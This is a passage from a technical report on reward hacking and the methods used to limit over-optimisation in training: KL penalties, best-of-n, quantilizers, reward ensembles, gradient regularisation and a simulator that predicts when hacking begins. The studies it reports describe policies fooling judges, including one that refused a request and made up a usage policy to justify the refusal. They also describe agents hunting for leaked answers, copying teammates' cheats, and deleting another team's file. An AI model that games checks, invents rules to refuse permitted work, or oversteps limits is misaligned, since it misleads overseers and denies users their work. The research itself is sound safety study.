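In the idealised case of a single prompt and exact gradients, stopping natural policy gradient early is equivalent to using a KL penalty. Each step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ηr), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After t steps, the policy is the same as the penalised optimum with β = 1/(ηt). In the example, with η = 0.1, stopping after 10 steps corresponds to β = 1 and gives a true reward of 0.54. The true reward peaks at 0.68 after 111 steps and falls back to 0.52 after 200. Ordinary policy gradient follows a different path because it changes the probabilities of rare responses more slowly, so it reaches the exploit later.

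The proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward peaks, so the designer needs the judge to decide when to stop. The theoretical stopping rule based on the angle between the two rewards does not need a judge, but it yields less improvement in the true reward.

Early stopping also applies one stopping point to every prompt, although performance may peak at different times on different prompts. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics without any penalty and tracked its accuracy by problem difficulty. In the categories that were hardest for the starting model, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250 and then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. In the easiest categories, it rose from 87.0% at step 250 to 88.0% at step 500, so no single checkpoint was best for both groups.

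The more serious risk is that the policy also learns to fool the held-out judge. Liu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps on scores from small judges and tested them with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the larger model's ratings eventually fell, so early stopping would have helped, but when the small judges reasoned first, the larger model's ratings became very high. One 8-billion-parameter policy had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate. GPT-4.1, the judge on a public benchmark, preferred this policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. A stopping rule based on either gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1 would not have ended the run in time.

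### Best-of-n and softer selection

Best-of-n changes no parameters, and n limits how strongly it can optimise. The selected response must be among the n draws, so selection can make a response at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw. In the example, best-of-n selects the exploit if it appears; otherwise it selects the good response if that appears. The chance of selecting the exploit is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and the chance of selecting the good response is 0.999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ.

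| n | Good | Exploit | True reward | KL divergence | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 64.1% | 1.0% | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| 35 | 94.1% | 3.4% | 0.76 | 2.15 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.72 | 2.44 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.29 | 4.56 | 5.91 |

The true reward peaks at n = 35 draws and is almost the same at n = 36. Beyond about 413 draws, selection is worse than taking the first response.

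The last column uses the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n. Wahi explains that this formula gives an upper bound. It is accurate when draws almost never repeat, as with long texts, but too high here because the same three responses keep recurring. As n grows, the formula's value rises without limit, while the actual divergence approaches log 1,000, or 6.91, the value for a policy that always gives the exploit.

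Best-of-n reaches a higher peak than the KL penalty in this example because it uses only the order of the scores. With β = 0.09, the exploit becomes 66 times as likely as it was at the start, and the good response 7 times as likely. With best-of-35, the exploit becomes 34 times as likely and the good response 9.5 times. Best-of-n also does better at a similar KL divergence. Best-of-15 has almost the same divergence as the policy with β = 0.09, about 1.35, and a slightly lower proxy reward, but its true reward is 0.73 instead of 0.68. This advantage depends on how extreme the exploit's score is. If the proxy gave the exploit 0.81 instead of 1, a KL penalty with β = 0.03 would reach a true reward of 0.79, while every result for best-of-n would stay the same.

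Best-of-n also requires n responses every time someone uses the model, whereas a trained policy needs only one. Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

Soft best-of-n also draws n responses, but chooses among them with probabilities proportional to exp(λr). At λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. If λ is fixed and n grows, it approaches the KL-penalised solution with β = 1/λ. Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses, keeps the highest-scoring one, and has only one setting to tune. If the proxy scores are spread evenly, it matches the average proxy reward of the KL-penalised solution with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher. Their HedgeTune method finds the best setting for each kind of selection, but it needs a set of responses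 with both proxy and true scores.

Softer selection has given modest benefits for robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, with each movement chosen from 75 candidates by task and safety scores. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better soft settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection removed most of that gain. No single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error.

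### Quantilizers

A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from the trusted distribution. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented the idea at a conference in 2016, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the results.

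In the example, the top tenth of the starting distribution consists of the good response (9.9%) and the exploit (0.1%). A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore gives the good response 99% of the time and the exploit 1%, for a true reward of 0.79. This is close to the maximum of 0.8 only because q happens to match the combined probability of the two higher-scoring responses. The true reward falls to 0.56 with q = 0.5 and to 0.72 with q = 0.01, and with q = 0.001 the quantilizer always gives the exploit.

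No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the trusted distribution. For any harm that actions can cause, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of sampling from the trusted distribution. The limit is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. It holds even if the designer does not know which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee can achieve a higher expected proxy reward. Best-of-10 meets the ten-times limit but reaches only 0.69 in the example, because all ten draws are ordinary 35% of the time.

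MIRI notes that the method depends strongly on the trusted distribution. If ordinary actions often have very good or very bad results, ten times their expected harm can be large. Quantilizers also behave poorly over repeated decisions. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten particular choices, each of which the trusted distribution makes 10% of the time. Sampling from that distribution completes the plan once in 10 billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could complete it every time if each choice ranked in the top tenth. Applying the quantilizer to whole plans would avoid this, but useful long plans may be just as rare.

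Experiments have been less favourable than the theory. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring human attempts at three tasks:

- **Mountain Car.** The proxy was how far to the right the car was, which an optimiser could raise by staying on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish.
- **Hopper.** The proxy was how far a one-legged robot leaned forward, and the optimiser made it fall over.
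- **Video Pinball.** The proxy was the game score, which an optimiser could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the optimisers on all three tasks. But imitating all the human attempts did somewhat better than quantilization on Mountain Car and Video Pinball. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. The amount of data may be one reason. The top 1% of the 3,835 Hopper attempts is about 38 examples, while the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four.

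Carey also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how much the proxy can underestimate the true reward. Without one, the quantilizer might avoid actions whose unmeasured benefits had made the demonstrations acceptable on average. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball met this condition.

### Scoring doubtful responses cautiously

A designer can lower the scores of responses whose reward may be inaccurate, instead of limiting the whole search. One way to find these responses is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ.

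Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. The first was the average, the second was the lowest score, and the third was

average − λ · variance

Suppose all five models give the good response 0.8, while four give the exploit 1.0 and the fifth gives it 0.2. The exploit's average is 0.84, so averaging still prefers it. Taking the lowest score instead gives the exploit 0.2, well below the good response's 0.8. The variance of the exploit's scores is 0.102, so with λ = 0.5 the third method gives it 0.789, just below the good response. With either cautious score, best-of-n would approach a true reward of 0.8 as n grew.

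The experiments used a larger reward model as the true reward and trained small proxies on either clean labels or labels of which 25% were wrong. In the main best-of-n comparison, the two cautious scores led to no over-optimisation up to 12,500 draws, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average for a single model, the ensembles improved the final true reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, eliminated it without a notable loss in performance.

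An ensemble of five reward models needs five times as many scores as a single model. Taking the lowest score can also penalise good responses that one model underrates. If all the models make the same mistake, their agreement makes the exploit look reliable. Wahi warns that judges that differ in other ways can still share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases, which repeated optimisation may then expose.

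Another method lowers the scores of unusual responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then penalises responses with large prediction errors, which indicate unfamiliarity. On GSM8K questions, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while this method's accuracy kept improving. However, a better answer can also be unusual. The paper criticises an earlier cautious method for rejecting such answers too often, and no score based only on unfamiliarity can distinguish a rare good response from an equally rare exploit.

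### Penalising only uncertain rewards

An ordinary KL penalty also limits how much the policy can favour responses that the proxy scores correctly. In the example, a penalty that kept only the exploit at its starting probability of 0.1% would let the good response take all the remaining probability, and the true reward could reach nearly 0.8. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) try to approximate this selective penalty for image generators in *GARDO*.

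GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of each batch. It measures uncertainty by comparing each image's rank under the proxy with its ranks under two other reward models. If an image beats 95% of its batch according to the proxy but only 30% on average according to the others, its uncertainty is 0.65. GARDO also gives more credit to good images that differ from the others in their group, to preserve variety.

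GARDO also replaces the reference policy with the current policy whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps. This stops the penalty from holding the policy close to an outdated model, but it also removes the overall limit on how far the policy can change. If each round reaches its penalised optimum, k rounds with penalty β give the same result as one round with β/k. In the three-response example, β = 0.18 gives a true reward of 0.60 after one round, 0.68 after two and 0.43 after four. A designer who updates the reference policy therefore still has to identify the exploit or stop in time.

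He and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks. One rewarded accurate text in images, and the other rewarded following complex descriptions. The table shows the proxy reward and the score from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that they did not use for training.

| Training | Text task, proxy | Text task, HPSv3 | Description task, proxy | Description task, HPSv3 |
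|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The full KL penalty protected image quality but removed much of the gain on the proxy. GARDO recovered nearly all of that gain. On a separate counting task, accuracy was 77% both with GARDO and without a penalty, compared with 56% for the penalty at β = 0.01 and 41% at β = 0.04. GARDO also did best at drawing ten objects after training on one to nine, with 38% accuracy compared with 28% for the run without a penalty.

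Still, GARDO did not remove the trade-off entirely. On the description task, the HPSv3 score was lower after training than before. On the text task, extending training from 600 to 1,400 steps raised the proxy to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51. This fits evidence from 2026 that such limits only slow the search for loopholes. GARDO also requires other reward models that do not share the proxy's errors. Whether it would be practical for video generators, which require far more computation, is a question He and colleagues leave open.

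### Gradient regularisation

Gradient regularisation, which does not measure distance from a reference policy, is based on the idea that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward. For instance, an odd arrangement of brackets might fool a judge, while a slightly different arrangement would not. The quality of an honest answer should change less abruptly under small edits.

The optimiser therefore maximises

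J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ‖∇J‖ is the length of its gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A policy has to climb a steep slope to reach a narrow peak, and the second term penalises steep slopes. To estimate the effect of this term, the training program calculates the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once after a small shift in the direction of the first gradient. In one mathematics experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the extra time hardly mattered.

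Ackermann and colleagues found that gradient regularisation outperformed a KL penalty in most of their tests. On instruction following, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with gradient regularisation won 59.2% of comparisons with the reference answers, up from 52.8% with a KL penalty. The difference was larger on school mathematics when a small language model judged the answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy that started at 37.5% accuracy fell to 1.9% without any limit, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. Policies in these experiments learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. When a program checked the answers instead, gradient regularisation brought a 0.5-billion-parameter model to 56.2% accuracy, better than training with or without a KL penalty.

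Ackermann and colleagues found that periodically resetting the reference policy also led to flatter peaks, provided training continued for a while after the reward stopped rising. In a summarisation task, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, but they made almost no difference to one of the four models tested. Weakening the KL penalty could not produce the same improvement, so the equivalence between k rounds and a penalty of β/k, which assumes that every round reaches its optimum, does not fully describe real training.

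Gradient regularisation will not help if the reward has a broad region of wrong but high-scoring behaviour, and may steer the policy there. A judge that gives every confident answer a high score might create such a region. The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption holds exactly for text. The models tested had at most 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the advantage holds for much larger ones.

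### When no strength is right

Suppose the good response in the three-response example is as rare as the exploit. The starting probabilities are now 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, and the rewards are unchanged.

| Limit | True reward, good response at 9.9% | True reward, good response at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.09 | 0.679 | 0.406 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.515 | 0.035 |
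| Best-of-35 | 0.765 | 0.493 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.294 | 0.254 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.498 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.720 | 0.480 |

The true reward now falls from the start under all three methods. Each increases the exploit's probability by at least as large a factor as the good response's, because the exploit has the higher score. Both responses start at the same probability, so the exploit is always at least as likely as the good response. The exploit's true reward is 0.5 below the ordinary response's, while the good response's is only 0.3 above it, so any optimisation lowers the average true reward.

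When both responses are this rare, light optimisation with best-of-n helps only if the good response is more than about 1.7 times as common as the exploit, which is the ratio of 0.5 to 0.3. With a KL penalty, the required ratio also depends on the size of the scores, and here it is about 2.8.

The designer therefore has to change the starting policy or the reward. If demonstrations raised the good response's probability to 1% and left the exploit at 0.1%, the true reward would peak at 0.63 with 141 draws. If the designer instead corrected the reward so that the exploit scored lowest, the true reward would reach 0.69 with 1,000 draws and get closer to 0.8 with more.

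Designers can also repair a reward during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a language model periodically examine rollouts and write penalties for bad behaviour that the reward model seems to score highly. A judge then applies these penalties to every rollout. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and produced better results. The method depends on the language model detecting an exploit, and a rare one may not appear in the rollouts it examines.

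## Choosing the reward and the training settings together

A reward that is good for one optimiser may not be good for another, whether it comes from a learned reward model, a hand-written function or an automatic checker. For example, a learned reward model that trains one policy quickly can leave another almost unchanged. Designers often assume otherwise when they settle on a reward and then tune the algorithm, or keep the algorithm and adjust the reward until training works.

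### Rewards that work with only one algorithm

Most hand-written rewards come from trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. They call a reward overfit to one training setup if another reward does worse in that setup but better across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments.

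The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each attempt lasts 200 steps. The agent can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true reward is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. The designer's reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

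Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, which learns Q-values, and varied the discount factor and the learning rate. They then tried 107 rewards with Q-learning, DDQN (Q-learning with a neural network), and A2C and PPO, which both adjust the policy directly. For each setup, they ranked the rewards by how much true reward the agents collected during training. The table compares these rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column shows the correlation converted into the approximate chance that the better of two rewards in one setup is also better in the other.

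| Setups compared | Rank correlation | Chance that two rewards keep their order |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 | 48% |
| A2C and DDQN | −0.01 | 50% |
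| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 | 46% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 | 47% |

So knowing which of two rewards works better with one discount factor predicts which works better with another only slightly better than chance. Random variation and near-ties push these figures towards 50%, so they probably overstate the disagreement. But some of the differences are far too large to be noise. One reward was 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 repeats, Q-learning agents with this reward were fed for about 47 of the 200 steps when the discount factor was 0.8, and for about 6 when it was 0.99. A likely reason is that the higher discount factor gives the agent larger values to learn. A constant reward of −1 per step adds up to −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 for γ = 0.8 and −100 for γ = 0.99, so the second agent's estimates have to change 20 times as much.

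Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task in an hour-long session. All but one added intermediate rewards, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the true reward alone. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had overfit it, meaning that they had earlier tried and dropped a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is generous, because a gain of 4 steps out of 200 with any one algorithm was enough. But some cases were extreme. One participant dropped a reward under which DDQN agents were fed for about 28 steps per attempt, and submitted one under which they were almost never fed.

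More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong when the food and water were in opposite corners, usually because they had scored each situation by how good it seemed without adding up what the agent would collect over a whole attempt. At some point, 83% of all participants scored situations this way. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Even if the agent reaches food nine steps away without getting thirsty, it earns 2.7 on the way and about 10 while eating, then loses about 9 on the thirsty walk back, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. Drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4.

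These results come from one toy task, and larger tasks may behave differently. Still, they undermine a common comparison, in which researchers tune a reward with their own algorithm and then show that a rival algorithm does worse on it. They also count against automated methods that search for the best reward, freeze it, and only then tune the network and the algorithm. Booth and colleagues suggest searching for the reward and the training settings together.

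### The point at which hacking takes over

The wrong optimiser often slows learning when the reward is hand-written. If the reward comes from an automatic checker with a loophole, the optimiser's settings can determine whether the model trains for long enough without exploiting the loophole for the run to be useful.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied this with 325 training runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered 33 recipes, each combining a starting policy with a problem order, a learning rate, a number of rollouts per problem and other settings. They built in two loopholes. In some environments, the model could supply its own, weaker version of the function that tests its code. In others, the checker also accepted code that passed only the examples shown in the prompt, so the model could hard-code those answers.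 A successful hack earned the same 3.5 points as a correct solution.

Here, the onset of hacking means the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took much longer to reach onset than policies that hacked less. For the same starting policy, the onset changed with the order of problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate, and it also varied between repeats of the same recipe. Part of the explanation may be that the initial hacking rate doesn't measure how common correct solutions are. When a hack and a correct solution earn the same reward, training mostly strengthens whichever is more common, so a hack can stay rare for a long time on problems the model already solves.

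Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 brought the onset forward, as did starting with the easiest problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that the easy-first order has this effect because it leaves the hard problems for the end, when correct solutions are rare and compete little with a hack the model has already found.

The rollout result needs careful interpretation because Deng and colleagues measure the onset in training steps. Each step covers 16 problems, so using 64 rollouts per problem instead of 16 produces four times as many rollouts per step. If the onset came after half as many steps, the model would still have produced twice as many rollouts before it.

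### How the simulator predicts the onset

Training a model repeatedly to find out when it starts hacking its reward takes a lot of compute, so Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that predicts when hacking will start without training the model. It tracks only how likely each behaviour is on each problem, not the network's parameters.

1. The designer samples responses from the starting policy and labels each one as correct, hacking or other. This gives three starting probabilities per problem.
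2. At each simulated step, the recipe determines which problems come up and how many rollouts each one gets. The simulator draws that many outcomes at random from the current probabilities.
3. Each outcome gets an advantage, calculated within its group as in GRPO.
4. The outcomes shift the odds of correct and hacking behaviour on every problem, including those not in the current batch. A hack that earns reward on one problem can therefore make hacks more likely on others.
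5. The simulator repeats these steps to the end of the run and notes the onset. A hundred such simulations give a range of likely onset times.

Apart from some smoothing over time, the shift in step 4 follows the rule

Δ_new = Δ + η(AΔ + b)

Here Δ is the total change so far in the log-odds of a behaviour relative to "other", and η follows the learning rate. The term AΔ strengthens or weakens tendencies that training has already created, and b adds new ones. Both depend on the outcomes in the batch. The simulator learns this dependence from a few real reference runs by adjusting its parameters until its predicted probabilities match the behaviour recorded at each step.

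For example, suppose a policy's responses to some problem start as 20% correct, 1% hacks and 79% others. If training raises the log-odds of correct responses relative to the others by 1, and those of hacks by 3, the responses become 35% correct, 13% hacks and 51% others. If the log-odds of hacks rise by 5 instead of 3, hacks make up 53% of responses. Odds grow exponentially with the change in log-odds, so when training raises the log-odds of hacks steadily, hacks can stay rare for most of a run and then quickly become the majority of responses.

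In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe, then used it to predict the onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted and actual orders of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five further runs of the same recipe was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

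The average makes both methods look slightly more accurate than they are, because it includes the recipe with a lower learning rate. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on that recipe, as would happen if none of its runs reached the onset before training ended. Without it, the errors rise to 12.9% and 26.9%.

They then used the simulator to pick four promising hand-designed orders for the problems, and tested these in real training against four ordinary ones: random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. On average, the chosen orders took 96.6% longer to reach the onset, or almost twice as long. The share of correct, honest solutions before the onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the delay did not come from learning less.

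The simulator can also rank problems by how strongly a hack on one encourages hacks on others. The top-ranked problems were not those with the most failures. In the environments with visible examples, ordinary wrong answers that happened to pass the examples were fairly common and hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded answers eventually dominated training. A designer who can only inspect a few dozen problems by hand could start with the highest-ranked ones.

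How much compute the simulator saves depends on how many recipes a designer wants to compare. Ten reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, and one run of the larger model takes about 49. But Deng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems to measure the starting probabilities, which is roughly as many rollouts as 20 training runs. The simulator also needs a detector for the loophole, so a hack that nobody has thought of would count as "other" and the simulator would not predict it.

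### Remedies for stalled learning that also speed up hacking

Sampling more rollouts and starting with easier tasks are standard remedies for a policy that rarely succeeds. If the checker has a loophole, they can also lead the policy to exploit it earlier.

The two effects grow at different rates as the number of rollouts increases. For example, a policy might solve a problem in 2% of attempts and hack it in 0.1%.

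| Rollouts per group | Chance of at least one correct solution | Chance of at least one hack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 73% | 6.2% |
| 256 | 99% | 23% |

Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per group makes a correct solution far more likely, which may be worth the extra risk of a hack. Going from 64 to 256 raises the chance of a correct solution by little more than a third but almost quadruples the chance of a hack, so it makes sense to stop adding rollouts once most groups contain a correct solution.

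The conflict over task order is probably easier to resolve, because the danger comes late in training, when only hard problems are left. Keeping some solvable problems in every batch would keep honest solutions in competition with reward hacks. Deng and colleagues do not report testing this mixture.

### Why penalties only slow the search

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether stronger penalties can stop hacking rather than just delay it, using written regulations instead of code. They built 72 simulated rule systems, of which 32 copy real regulations whose loopholes regulators or courts later closed or tried to close. They removed these amendments and trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to write plans that score well under the remaining rules. The prompt never asked for loopholes. Another model translated each plan into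 actions and calculated the score. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the program added a rule against it to the next prompt.

On the real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes behind the removed amendments. Best-of-n with the same number of attempts found 54%, so the model had much of this ability before training. Some of the ability may be memory, since the model could have read about these well-documented loopholes. Memory is less of a concern with invented rule systems that contain planted loopholes. On those, the trained model still found about 52% of the loopholes, but best-of-n found 61%.

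Liu and colleagues then tried to discourage the search by multiplying all the penalties in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the model found in total. A loophole complies with the letter of the rules, so it often avoids the penalties however large they are. On three of the regulations, they also tried a KL penalty, an entropy term, a lower sampling temperature and periodic resets of the trained weights. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 worked best, reducing the share of loopholes the model found from 70% with none of these measures to 57%. It worked by making the attempts less varied, which would also make good honest plans harder to find.

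Adding rules did not stop the model from finding loopholes either. When training continued for 100 rounds instead of 10, scores peaked early but new loopholes kept appearing. Many later plans used the same mechanism as before, reworded to fit the new rule, because the rule had banned a visible symptom without removing the underlying incentive. In these experiments, the optimiser determined only how soon the model found a loophole that the rules had left open. Language models simulated and judged the outcomes, and Liu and colleagues did not test human review or formal checks of the rules.

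### Repairing a reward from the behaviour it produced

A designer who sees a policy misbehave can edit the reward by hand, but this brings back trial and error. Learning a new reward from human preferences avoids that but needs many comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written reward and learn only a correction g:

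r_new = r_proxy + g

One method is to train a policy on the current reward, then compare its rollouts with those of a reference policy, which can perform quite poorly. A person says which rollout in each pair is better. A network learns a correction to the reward, g, from all the comparisons so far, and a new policy is trained on the corrected reward. This repeats, so the comparisons concentrate on whatever the optimiser has just exploited.

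Suppose the proxy gives an exploit a return of 10 and an ordinary rollout a return of 6, but the person prefers the ordinary one. The correction could satisfy this preference by lowering the exploit's return by 5 or raising the ordinary rollout's by 5, but raising it would also reward the mediocre actions in that rollout. The training objective therefore penalises corrections to the preferred rollout, and it penalises corrections to both rollouts when the proxy already ranks the pair correctly. These penalties fade over the rounds, in case the proxy's fault is that it scores good behaviour too low.

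Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on versions of the traffic, Covid and insulin tasks, and on a grid where the agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. The method matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, with fewer comparisons. Rewards learned from scratch were less stable on three, and policies sometimes got worse as more preferences were added, because a small change in the reward could change the policy completely. The experiments used only three random seeds and simulated the preferences from the true reward, so real people's judgements may give weaker results.

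The repaired rewards also worked for new policies trained with different random seeds. Training for longer than during the repair gave equal or better results in the traffic and Covid tasks, but in the insulin task performance eventually fell. A repair corrects the flaws that training has exposed so far, and longer training can expose others. A designer who plans a longer final run should therefore collect another round of comparisons after training for that long.

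### Closing loopholes in coding environments

In coding, the designer can often remove a loophole instead of correcting the score it earns. Many training tasks give the model code from a real software project as it was before a repair, then use hidden tests to check whether the model's own repair works. If the copy still contains traces of the project's later history, the model can look up the real repair and pass without solving the problem. Hardened environments remove these traces, keep the hidden tests out of reach and block internet access.

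Hardening prevents a hack from earning reward, but it does not remove the habit from a model that has already learned it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, in an environment with no answer to find. Nearly all the models searched for one in some tasks. They usually began honestly and searched when they got stuck. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which had one flagged action that Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui interprets the searching as a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but Gui did not have access to the models' training, and some of the flagged actions, such as listing installed software, can have innocent explanations.

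Gui had chosen the tasks for their high reward variance, and the attempts clustered on the tasks where it was highest. A designer would also select these tasks for training, because they produce groups with mixed outcomes. So if a designer only has time to check some environments for leaks, the most informative ones should be checked first.

Where several agents share their work, the designer also has to remove hacks from the shared record. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with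 32% for agents who had seen an empty record. The experiments involved no training, so the hack spread only through what the agents read.

### How often released models cheat

Rates of cheating now differ greatly between released models. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a reward-hacking benchmark that gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the company runs each variant five times. The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

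| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The company's definition is broader than this report's definition of reward hacking. It includes crossing boundaries to finish a task, as when an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. A handful of runs could easily explain the gap between the first two models, but not the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

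The three Gemini models come from one developer, but their rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that such rates depend on choices made in training. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity tasks and similarly concluded that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026). The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives the rates in those tests as 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.4% to 14.1% for three GPT-5 models, over 475 runs each. Neither set of tests shows which techniques caused the differences, because the developers do not publish their full training recipes.

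### Matching the settings to the reward

The table gives starting points for four common kinds of reward. Its advice for automatic checkers is based mainly on evidence from small models and two loopholes, and its advice for hand-written rewards is based mainly on evidence from simple simulated tasks.

| Reward | Settings that suit it | First failure to expect | What to change then |
|---|---|---|---|
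| Exact but rare success signal | Large groups of rollouts, easier tasks first, little or no KL penalty | No successes, so the reward stays flat | The starting policy or the tasks: add demonstrations or start attempts closer to the goal |
| Hand-written dense reward | The algorithm, discount factor and learning rate planned for the final run, with several random seeds | The policy collects intermediate rewards and never finishes the task | The reward: compare total returns over whole attempts, then remove or repair the term responsible |
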